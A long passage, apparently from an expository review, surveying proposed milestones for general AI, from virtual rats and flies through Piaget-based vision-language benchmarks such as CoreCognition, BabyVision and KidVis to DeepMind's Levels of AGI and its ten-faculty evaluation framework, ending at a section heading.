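Even when a simulation connects brain and body in a full loop, a virtual animal can match a real one's movements without working like it inside. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) joined a worm's connectome to a fly's body, then trained an artificial network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combination walked very much like a fly. Since worms have no legs, the realistic walk must have come from the training and the fly's body,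 not from anything the worm's brain had evolved to do. Reproducing an animal's behavior at one stage may therefore not reveal the principles that developers hope to reuse in the next.

### Simulated rats and the other stages

For *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues recorded 607 hours of rats moving freely and tracked 23 points on their bodies. They used 847 five-second clips to train a neural network to make a virtual rat copy the real ones. At each step, the network receives the real rat's movements for the next fraction of a second and computes the forces to apply at the virtual rat's joints. The network could copy movements it had not trained on, including rearing and grooming. Small errors built up, so the software reset the virtual rat when it drifted too far from the real one.

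The network's activity also predicted activity in two of the rats' brain regions better than any measured feature of their movements did. The researchers later fixed a software bug that had wrongly excluded many neurons (*Author Correction*, 2025). The total rose from 2,092 to 3,831, and the conclusions stayed the same. The virtual rat comes closer than most models to the standard Feather and colleagues propose, but it couldn't pass an embodied Turing test because it needs a real rat to show it what to do next.

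A newer virtual rat can choose its own movements. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes SCAMPER, a system that learns when to switch between two ways of moving. In one, it adjusts a likely continuation of its current movement to serve a goal. In the other, it samples from the movements a rat in that position might make next, which helps it explore. In a foraging task, SCAMPER was the only system tested that could still find treats when they were far from its starting point.

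The researchers also compared its gait with that of real rats. For each of 18 measurements, they divided the difference between the virtual and real averages by the standard deviation of the real data. The table gives the mean of these differences, so lower numbers mean a gait closer to that of real rats. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) is an earlier imitation method, and the last row shows a network that learned purely by trial and error.

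| Virtual rat | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| MIMIC-MJX | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Trial and error only | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

If the real measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen one will be about 0.8 standard deviations from the average. SCAMPER's walk was therefore well within the normal range, but its gallop was noticeably off. SCAMPER trained on only one hour of data, which contained no trotting or galloping, so it had to develop both gaits without examples. MIMIC-MJX couldn't match speeds above half a metre per second and never trotted or galloped.

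SCAMPER's training data covered only walking, rearing, sitting still and grooming. The virtual rat is blind and deaf but has a simple scent signal and a sense of its own body. It has no muscles and moves by applying forces directly at its joints. An observer might mistake it for a real rat after watching it walk for a few seconds, but would not after watching it for a day.

Progress on the other stages is also partial. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, review a virtual worm that zigzags towards attractive things as real worms do, and a virtual zebrafish larva that responds to visual motion as real larvae do. For non-human primates, they describe a model that replays recorded arm movements. They also warn that simulations can easily produce plausible results and give researchers false confidence.

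Nobody has yet shown that passing one stage makes the next easier. The strongest sign of carry-over is that *MIMIC-MJX* applied one training method to a rat, a fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm. But each needed its own body model, recordings and training, so only the method carried over. Zador and colleagues hope that skills will carry over too.

### The ladder objection

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made the main objection to ranking species. Living species are branches of a tree, but comparative psychologists often arranged them in a series, such as fish, rat, monkey and human, as though each had developed from the one before. Rats are not descended from today's fish, and fish are not descended from flies. Each has evolved separately for a long time since their last common ancestor and has developed its own specialities.

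A later test therefore doesn't necessarily include the earlier ones. Flies fly and rats don't, so an AI system could pass the rat test without passing the fly test. The species would then not work as a series of staged milestones.

Colombo and Scarf (2020) conclude in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* that the cognitive abilities of non-human vertebrates do not differ in kind. They argue that apparent differences in kind arise because experimenters fail to allow for the circumstances of the test, and that species differ in degree, mainly in how much experimenters have to allow for those circumstances. If they are right, the tests for fish, rodents and non-human primates would not mark the arrival of new kinds of thinking.

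One reply is to order abilities instead of species. Researchers can compare living animals to work out roughly when an ability appeared and which older abilities it needed. Moving towards food probably came before remembering where food was, and this ordering doesn't require ranking rats above flies. Zador and colleagues appeal to evolutionary history in a similar way.

The reply justifies the order of the milestones but not the current tests, because each test covers everything a species does, including its specialities. It would be more consistent to test one shared ability at a time in several virtual animals. For example, researchers could test whether a virtual fly, fish and rat can each return to a remembered place, and then move on to a harder ability.

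### Whether species differ in general intelligence

A single scale could still make sense if one general ability explained most of the differences between species. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers have also reported such a factor in other primates, mice, dogs and some birds. It typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in scores.

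Those results mostly come from comparing individuals of the same species. Even if some mice are better than others at every task, species may not differ in the same way. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, compared species directly and found that the differences centred on a general factor, especially among apes and Old World monkeys. But *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment on long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, both Old World monkeys, in which the two species differed in particular abilities and not in a general one.

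Flaim and Blaisdell (2020) reviewed the animal research in *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence* and found inconsistent results, with some similarities to humans. Statistical methods may explain part of the inconsistency. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) argues that the field relies heavily on methods that can mislead when misapplied. Even when a common factor appears, it may not be intelligence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports one in dogs but treats it as only a statistical pattern until further evidence ties it to general intelligence.

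None of this evidence supports a scale from worms to primates, since the species compared were all primates. A general factor also wouldn't show how general any one animal or AI system is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* describes how scores vary across a population. Suppose every animal in a group can do only three simple tasks, and the animals that do better at one also do better at the other two. The group would have a strong general factor, but none of its members would have broad abilities.

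### Whether AI must pass through animal abilities

Even a well-founded order of animal abilities would track progress towards general AI only if AI systems had to develop those abilities in the same order. LeCun and his co-authors on the 2022 proposal think that animal abilities are the missing foundation. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, takes a similar view. In a 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

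Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagrees that AI has to start from animals. In a 2025 essay, he described language models as a different kind of mind, closer to ghosts than to animals, because they come from imitating human writing and not from evolution. If so, they could acquire abilities in a different order from animals.

The evidence now favours Karpathy's view of the order of the milestones. In 2026, AI systems without animal-like bodies proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, although no virtual animal could yet pass for a living rat. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's claim that abstract thought depends on a much older ability to perceive and move. The models may have acquired this foundation from text written by people with bodies, but that would mean an AI system can get what it needs without passing through the animal stages itself.

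The proofs don't refute the argument's other half, that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning. If abstract thought is a small, recent addition, it isn't surprising that machines could master it before they could move like a squirrel. Language models from 2024 did worse than children in the Animal-AI arena, though the format held them back. Han and colleagues also had a language model control their simulated mouse, and it took risks much as the other AI agents did. This result fits the idea of a different kind of mind, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't be careful.

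The dispute therefore depends partly on what general AI has to include. If it covers only intellectual tasks, the success of language models is strong evidence that animal-level movement is not a necessary stage. If it also covers physical work, as Zador and colleagues intend, AI will need many of the abilities on their list.

A robot wouldn't need to pass for an animal to be useful. Critics of brain-inspired AI often point out that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that planes don't have to match birds, whereas AI does aim to match people, and that anyone building a machine to fly through dense forest and land on a branch should pay close attention to birds. This is a good reason to learn from animals, but a useful robot only has to reach the branch, and we can test that without requiring it to fly like a bird.

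## Stages of child development as milestones

Children also acquire abilities in a rough order. The ladder objection doesn't apply to this order, because an older child has developed from a younger one. The best-known account of it comes from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who founded the study of how children's thinking develops. Researchers have used Piaget's stages, and later findings about infants, to build tests for AI. Models that handle both language and images often do well on tests of abilities that children acquire late, but badly on tests of some that children acquire early.

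### Piaget's four stages

Piaget divided development into four stages, each with its own kind of thinking. The ages are approximate.

In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about age 2, infants learn by sensing and moving. In one classic task, an experimenter hides a toy under cup A several times and lets the infant find it, then moves the toy to cup B while the infant watches. Younger infants often keep looking under cup A.

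In the preoperational stage, which lasts until about 6 or 7, children can talk, draw and remember, but can't yet combine what they know in a logically consistent way. The main AI benchmark based on Piaget has no tests for this stage, which its designers treat as a transition to the next.

In the concrete operational stage, which lasts until about 11 or 12, children can reason logically about physical things. For example, when an experimenter pours water from a tall, narrow glass into a short, wide one, they say the amount of water is the same, an understanding that Piaget called conservation. Younger children typically say the amount has changed because the water level is lower.

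In the formal operational stage, people can reason about abstract and hypothetical matters. Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder gave children a weight on a string and asked what determines how fast it swings. Adolescents could work it out by changing one thing at a time, such as the length of the string.

Later research revised this account, especially for infants. Piaget thought that infants develop object permanence gradually by acting on things. In the 1980s, psychologists began to measure where infants look instead of what they reach for. They show an infant an impossible event, such as an object passing through a solid barrier, and check whether the infant looks longer at it than at a possible one. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such experiments found that infants keep track of hidden objects from the age of three and a half months.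 An older infant who fails the two-cup task may therefore know that the toy still exists and fail for another reason, such as a habit of reaching for cup A.

Many psychologists now think infants have some "core knowledge" of objects, space and number from very early on. Others see development as continuous. Memory for strings of random digits, for example, improves steadily through early childhood. Piaget's order of stages is still useful, but the age at which a child reaches a milestone can depend heavily on the test.

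### The 2012 roadmap

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) maps the route to general AI, using Piaget's stages as one axis. The other axis is based on the work of Lev Vygotsky, a psychologist who stressed what children learn from other people and their culture. The map ends at a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. As a practical goal, the article adopts the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's proposal that machines should be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay.

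The article places seven scenarios on the map, counting the robot and virtual versions of preschool separately. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, since few researchers seem to have run the scenarios as written.

| Scenario | What the system must do | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video games | Learn a wide range of games, including unfamiliar ones, from picture, sound and score | Partly met |
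| Virtual preschool | Talk, build and play in a simulated room, with thinking like a young child's | Partly met |
| Robot preschool | Do the same with a physical body | Not known to be met |
| Reading | Pass the reading assessments that schools give young children | Met for text, less clearly for picture books |
| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into film or pictures, and describe a film in words | Partly met |
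| School | Keep up with a real high-school class, socially as well as academically | Academic part met |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee | Not known to be met |

The school scenario gives the system its lessons in symbolic form, so it doesn't have to see or hear. Language models can now do mathematics far beyond the high-school curriculum. But the scenario also includes a survey of the classmates and may measure whether the system's presence helps them learn, which is a different achievement from doing mathematics.

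The last scenario is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever complete it. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker and serve the coffee in another room. The householder may answer questions but not help physically. Adams and colleagues think that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in different homes. The same children can also pass primary-school reading tests. Of these two tasks, AI has clearly managed only the reading tests.

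Adams and colleagues decided not to rank the abilities because some researchers started with perception and movement while others started with language and logic, and a fixed order would have favoured one group. They suggested judging overall progress by how many of 14 areas of ability, such as memory, planning and social interaction, a system covered. A system that did well on tasks covering half the areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress in their view, and 90% would be "almost there". However, two systems could each cover a different half of the areas, so the percentage doesn't show which abilities a system has.

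### Twelve abilities in CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoreCognition, the main benchmark that follows Piaget's order. It has 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities from three of his four stages. Li and colleagues gave it to 230 vision-language models (language models that can also take images as input) and tried 11 wordings of the prompt.

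To test object permanence, an evaluator might show a model a video of a ball being hidden under one of several cups, which are then shuffled, and ask where the ball is. The questions are deliberately harder than the tests psychologists give to children because the models have much more knowledge. A model that fails the object permanence questions might therefore still pass a version designed for infants.

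The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for three of the models. GPT-4o and o1 are from OpenAI, and InternVL3-78B is an open model that anyone can download.

| Stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensorimotor | Telling where objects begin and end | 86 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity of objects | 79 | 63 | 64 | 61 |
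| Sensorimotor | Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 74 |
| Sensorimotor | Spatial relations | 76 | 68 | 61 | 65 |
| Sensorimotor | Constancy of size, shape and colour | 91 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 57 |
| Concrete operational | Taking another's perspective | 92 | 43 | 55 | 74 |
| Concrete operational | Conservation | 89 | 70 | 78 | 77 |
| Concrete operational | Classes and subclasses | 72 | 58 | 75 | 50 |
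| Formal operational | Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 | 35 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 | 58 |
| Formal operational | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 | 92 |

People scored about the same across the stages, averaging 84%, 86% and 87%. The o1 model averaged 70%, 71% and 90%, so it trailed people on the first two stages and beat them on the last. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern across the models, and it remained after they accounted for some questions being easier to guess than others.

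The results do not neatly reverse Piaget's order. GPT-4o did worst on the middle stage, averaging 57%, compared with 71% on the first. InternVL3-78B did best on the first stage and worst on the last, mainly because it did badly at understanding intentions.

The placement of some abilities is also debatable. Li and colleagues put tool use in the last stage, but Adams and colleagues list simple tool use among the milestones of the first two years. Almost every leading model did extremely well on tool use, but the models only had to answer questions about pictures of tools, not handle them. Without tool use, GPT-4o's last-stage average falls from 87% to 81%, which is still well above its first-stage average.

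Larger models had little advantage on the early abilities. Of the nine abilities in the first two stages, seven improved significantly less with model size than the late abilities did, and perspective-taking got worse. On 10 of the 12 abilities, models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than similar models without this training. Adding a short description of the relevant concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than six percentage points, so some failures may occur because a model doesn't apply knowledge it has.

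Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between three early abilities (permanence, continuity and spatial relations) and most late ones. If the late abilities depended on the early ones, models that were good at the early ones should also have been good at the late ones. Scores on most of the 12 abilities did predict scores on public benchmarks. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that core knowledge supports more advanced abilities, but it may also be that generally better models do better on most tests.

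### Concept Hacking

A model can give the right answer to a question about core knowledge for the wrong reason. To check for this, Li and colleagues used a method they call Concept Hacking. They made a second version of each of 45 questions, changing the picture so that the same question had the opposite answer.

One scene shows a bridge that seems to narrow as it runs into the distance. If the question is whether the far end is really narrower, the right answer is no, because the narrowing is an effect of perspective. In an altered version, the bridge really would taper, and the right answer would be yes.

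A model that relies on appearances would answer yes both times, getting only the altered version right. A model that has learned that bridges in photographs are usually the same width throughout would answer no both times, getting only the original right. Li and colleagues credit a model with core knowledge only if it gets both right, which requires using the evidence in the picture. They call getting only the original right a shortcut, and treat a wrong answer to the original as a lack of core knowledge, regardless of the model's answer to the altered version.

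People did equally well on both versions. Most models scored above chance on both, but almost all did better on one than the other. One group of models did well on the altered versions and worse than chance on the originals. Another group, which included GPT-4o, one of the best models on the main benchmark, did the reverse. The check used only 45 pairs for 12 abilities, too few to show which abilities the shortcuts affect most, but it gives good reason to doubt that a high CoreCognition score always means understanding.

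### Comparing models with children

CoreCognition's human comparison group included no children, so the benchmark can't show what age a model's performance resembles. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 (1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada). It tested 22 vision-language models on six tasks from the same project: vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind (working out what other people believe or feel), matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of pictures) and mental rotation.

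The test software gave harder questions to children who were doing well, so their percentages of correct answers aren't directly comparable. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated an ability score θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the basic version of their method, the chance of a correct answer is e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)). A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance. The full version also allows for guessing. With these estimates, the researchers could work out how each child would probably have done on unseen questions.

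The models did well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly in one of the analyses. All the models scored close to chance (50%) on mental rotation, which requires choosing between a rotated shape and its mirror image. Even the best models struggled with matrix reasoning. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the weakness is specific to these models.

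Total scores can hide large differences in how models and children think. Suppose children are shown four pictures and must choose the one that matches "the cat is chased by the dog". 60% choose the right picture, 30% choose the one where the cat is chasing the dog, and 5% choose each of two unrelated pictures. One model gives the same answers in the same proportions. Another also gets 60% right, but it chooses one of the unrelated pictures 30% of the time and each of the other two wrong pictures 5% of the time. Both models match the children's total score, but only the first seems to share their difficulty in working out who is chasing whom.

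Tan and colleagues measure this kind of difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, they multiply the share of children who chose it by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the model's share, then add up the results. In the example, the divergence is 0 for the first model and about 0.45 for the second. They asked each model every question at least ten times to estimate how often it chose each answer.

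On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models made errors most like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models made errors more like those of more able children. This is some evidence that models improve on these tasks along a path similar to children's. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

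Models and children also had difficulty with different questions within the same task. Children were relatively good at addition and bad at fractions, while the hardest mathematics questions for models involved counting objects in a picture. A model could therefore match a ten-year-old's mathematics score but fail at something a much younger child can do.

Small changes in the test can also affect scores a lot. One small model's mathematics score ranged from 28% to 57% depending on the prompt. Tan and colleagues used one simple prompt for all the main tests, which makes the comparison fairer but may understate what some models can do.

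### Visual puzzles: BabyVision and KidVis

Two benchmarks from January 2026 focus on vision and try to keep language and general knowledge out of the questions. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles of 22 kinds, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

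In one puzzle, three pieces of rubbish each have a line leading to a coloured bin, and the lines cross. Gemini described following each line, but switched lines at crossings and matched two of three items to the wrong bins. Chen and colleagues think models lose this kind of detail when they turn an image into something like a verbal description. In a task that involved counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, no model scored above 20.5%, while the adults scored 100%.

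To compare models with children, the researchers gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 schoolchildren, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds, a gap of four puzzles. The results give only a rough idea of a model's level because there were so few puzzles and all the children came from one school population.

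*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger test but a much smaller group of children. Its 500 multiple-choice questions, of ten kinds, cover six visual abilities that children should have by the age of 6 or 7. Children averaged 95.3%, GPT-5 67.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5%, while none of the open models reached 40%. GPT-5 scored highest on visual memory (82%) and lowest on tracking (48%).

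The children's average comes from only three children, enough to show that some six-year-olds can answer nearly all the questions but too few to show how well six-year-olds usually do or how much they vary. The 28-point gap is probably real, but it would be a mistake to convert GPT-5's score into an age.

Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes rely on prior knowledge instead of the image. For example, a model shown a cat with five legs may answer that it has four. Size made little difference among three families of open models, and one family did slightly worse with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than with 8 billion.

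### Conservation and object permanence in 2026

Two more studies from 2026 examine single milestones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 models on Piaget's conservation tasks, using frames from 192 videos. The videos show someone pouring liquid into a glass of a different shape, spreading out a row of coins, moving a straw or flattening a piece of modelling dough.

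The quantity stays the same in all of these videos, so a model could get full marks by always answering "same". The researchers therefore made 192 matching videos in which the quantity changes. Models that did better on one set tended to do worse on the other. Most had a strong tendency to answer "same" whatever the video showed.

Each question had three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get both members of a pair right about 11% of the time. Of the 112 models, 82 scored under 10% on this measure. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision got more than a third of the pairs right. Six adults who answered a sample of the questions got 98% of them right.

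Luo and colleagues then replaced the frames with blank white images. The models still mostly answered "same", so much of the tendency must come from the wording of the question. With the real frames, the models answered only about 60% of the conservation questions correctly, fewer than with the blank ones. Adding more frames didn't reliably help, and larger models were hardly any better at conservation.

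A preschool child who fails the water task judges by how the water looks and says the amount has changed. The typical model makes the opposite mistake and says the amount is the same even after someone has changed it. It has probably learned from text that pouring water doesn't change its volume, but it can't reliably tell whether the water was only poured. Both fail the milestone, but it would be wrong to say the model is at the preoperational stage.

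Zhang and colleagues tested object permanence and solidity in 14 systems that generate video. Each system received the first half of an animation and had to produce the rest. In one animation, three balls roll into a tunnel side by side. Google's Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth ball at the exit. In another, a ball is under the front cup on a turntable, which then makes half a turn. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but lifted the cup now at the front, not the one with the ball.

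The researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million such animations. People who compared pairs of videos ranked it third of the 14 systems and first among the four that continue a video from its last frame. Its rating implies that people would prefer its video to that of the next best of those four about 78% of the time. But its training animations came from the same 150 templates as the test, so its training covered every kind of question. It did best on objects hidden by a moving screen but only eighth best on collisions. The rankings also show only which videos people preferred, without a pass mark or a comparison with infants.

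### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Newer models have narrowed some of the gaps. In January 2026, the best open model scored 22.2% on BabyVision, and Gemini, the best model overall, scored 49.7%. By June, the open model Kimi K2.6 had reached 68.5%, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. This narrowed the gap between the best model and the adults from 44 percentage points to 26. Some of the gain might come from tools, if the model could crop and enlarge parts of the image.

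The older results also show progress between generations. On KidVis, GPT-4o scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 67%. On CoreCognition, o1 did better than GPT-4o at intuitive physics, conservation and perspective-taking, but was hardly better at object permanence. These gains are consistent with the finding that size makes little difference, because that finding compares models by parameter count, while a new generation can also differ in training data, training methods and how it processes images.

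Models had not improved at mental rotation by June 2026, when GPT 5.3 still scored close to chance. The models tested on CoreCognition date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. There seem to be no results on these benchmarks for the strongest models of late 2026, and some of the weaknesses may already be gone.

### Why a single mental age misleads

Psychologists can use mental age to turn a child's test results into a stage of development. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. In 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test for French schoolchildren with typical scores for each age. In 1912, William Stern proposed the intelligence quotient (IQ), which divides mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman popularised it in a 1916 version of Binet and Simon's test.

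Suppose a model has the vocabulary of an average 18-year-old and the spatial skill of an average 4-year-old. Averaging the two gives an age of 11, which understates its vocabulary by seven years and overstates its spatial skill by seven. Someone who relied on that average might not trust the model to explain a contract, even though it could, and might ask it how to get a sofa round a bend in the stairs, which is beyond its ability.

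The model's mental age also depends on the mix of tests. With five tests of vocabulary and one of spatial skill, the model has a mental age of (5 × 18 + 4) / 6, or about 16. With one test of vocabulary and five of spatial skill, the same model has a mental age of about 6. The test designer can therefore change the result by about nine years through the choice of tests alone.

Mental age can also mislead about progress. If an earlier version of the model had the vocabulary of a 12-year-old and the same spatial skill as the current version, its mental age was 8. The rise from 8 to 11 looks like three years of all-round development, although the model's spatial skill hasn't improved.

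Children's abilities are also uneven, and psychologists have long criticised single scores for this reason. But a 14-year gap between a child's abilities would be extraordinary, so mental age is at least a rough guide to what a child can do. For a model, it is more useful to report each ability separately. Some abilities may not correspond to any age. For example, a model that scores 50% on a two-choice rotation test has done no better than chance.

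### Whether a reversed order is still informative

If AI acquires abilities in a different order from children, the stages no longer work as successive measures of progress. Defenders of developmental tests can reply that the order is itself a finding about how AI differs from people. It also shows which milestones are worth tracking. If a model already has an adult's vocabulary, another high vocabulary score adds little information, while success at mental rotation would be evidence of a new ability.

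This is a good reply, though it changes the purpose of the tests from measuring a system's progress along a single path to describing its abilities and finding what is missing. Li and colleagues go further and argue that core knowledge may be something every general intelligence needs, since other animals share some of it. They accept that AI might instead reach general intelligence by a different path from people.

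It is also unclear whether the reversal really reflects development. Most of the early abilities in these tests involve looking closely at a picture, while a model can answer many of the later questions with knowledge from text. The pattern could therefore come from models being better with language than with vision. LEVANTE-bench offers some support for this explanation, because models did badly on matrix reasoning, which uses pictures and almost no language but involves abstract rules that Piaget would have placed late. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing early abilities in words and late ones in pictures.

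## Levels set by comparison with human performance

Researchers can also measure what share of adults an AI system outperforms at a given task. This kind of scale doesn't assume that abilities appear in a particular order, so it avoids the main problem with stages based on child development. But a system's rank varies by task, so researchers have to decide how to combine the ranks into a level or a score.

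### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems on performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do).

Performance has six levels. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator. An "Emerging" system, at level 1, is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. The next three levels compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these would be adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of this group, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, at level 5, outperforms everyone.

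Each level has a narrow and a general version. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso narrow AI because each does one thing extremely well. The general version covers AI that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and judged that no system had yet reached the higher general levels.

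The scheme is modelled on the levels of driving automation, which run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. It was meant to give AI a similar common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. In *Import AI 348*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) welcomed the idea and hoped that people defining AGI in policy could point to these levels, because the levels rest on human performance, which is measurable.

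The analogy is loose because the driving levels describe who drives and under what conditions, not how well the car drives. A closer match is the same paper's autonomy scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from performance because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

Morris and colleagues did not include a test in their paper. To count as Competent AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but they left open which tasks to include and how many make up "most". Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 20th percentile on the other 40. It is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means at least 80. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) builds on the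 same levels but notes that it is hard to pinpoint which stage current AI has reached.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

DeepMind's 2026 successor gives each system a profile instead of a level. Burnell and colleagues, whose team included Morris, want to know how far AI is from having all the cognitive capabilities that people have. They divide these into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

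- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching approach)

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The evaluation has three steps. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible and vary in difficulty and format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. The evaluators should keep the tasks private, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results.

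Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Third, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. They should also estimate the uncertainty, partly because a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

The human sample is the representative group of adults with a secondary education that Burnell and colleagues propose, so its median differs from the median in *Levels of AGI*. On questions about contract law, for example, *Levels of AGI* would compare a system with people who know contract law, while the newer scale would compare it with adults in general, most of whom don't. A system could easily score above the median for adults in general and below the median for people who know contract law.

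According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks on that last system, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

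Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. But people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, a pattern that *g* summarises. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is one in 11. A system that only just passed each median would therefore have fewer weak spots than most people.

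Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use the system as a whole and developers often don't disclose how its parts fit together. But a history quiz, for example, no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz then measures how well both can search.

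### The competition to supply missing tests

When Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026, some of its ten faculties lacked good tests. DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes and gave entrants a month to build new tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

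The results came out on 1 June. GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four $25,000 grand prizes. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), GAUGE checks whether a model that recognises its own uncertainty also acts on it by declining to answer. Its designers tried it on eight models, using questions about mathematics, logic and facts.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through, won one of the two $10,000 prizes for tests of executive functions. In the farm games, a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. In one run, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the designers, treats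 this as a failure to change plan, much like the sunk-cost fallacy in people.

The designers tried the battle games, the harder set, on five people, who found them easy. This is useful evidence that the rules are clear, but five people are far too few to establish a human median. zxsimon also concedes that the games don't closely match real work and that the designers didn't show that scores stay consistent across different prompts.

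The judging drew complaints. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News alleged that another grand-prize entry was AI-generated. The piece gives little evidence beyond their impressions, and an AI-written test could still be sound.

The competition therefore produced new tests but didn't complete the framework, which also needs a large human sample for every faculty. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published in March were of hypothetical systems, and there still seems to be no published profile of a real model across all ten faculties.

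DeepMind later launched a different kind of test, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November. It uses 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). An average score can hide unreliability. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

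### A percentage based on a theory of intelligence

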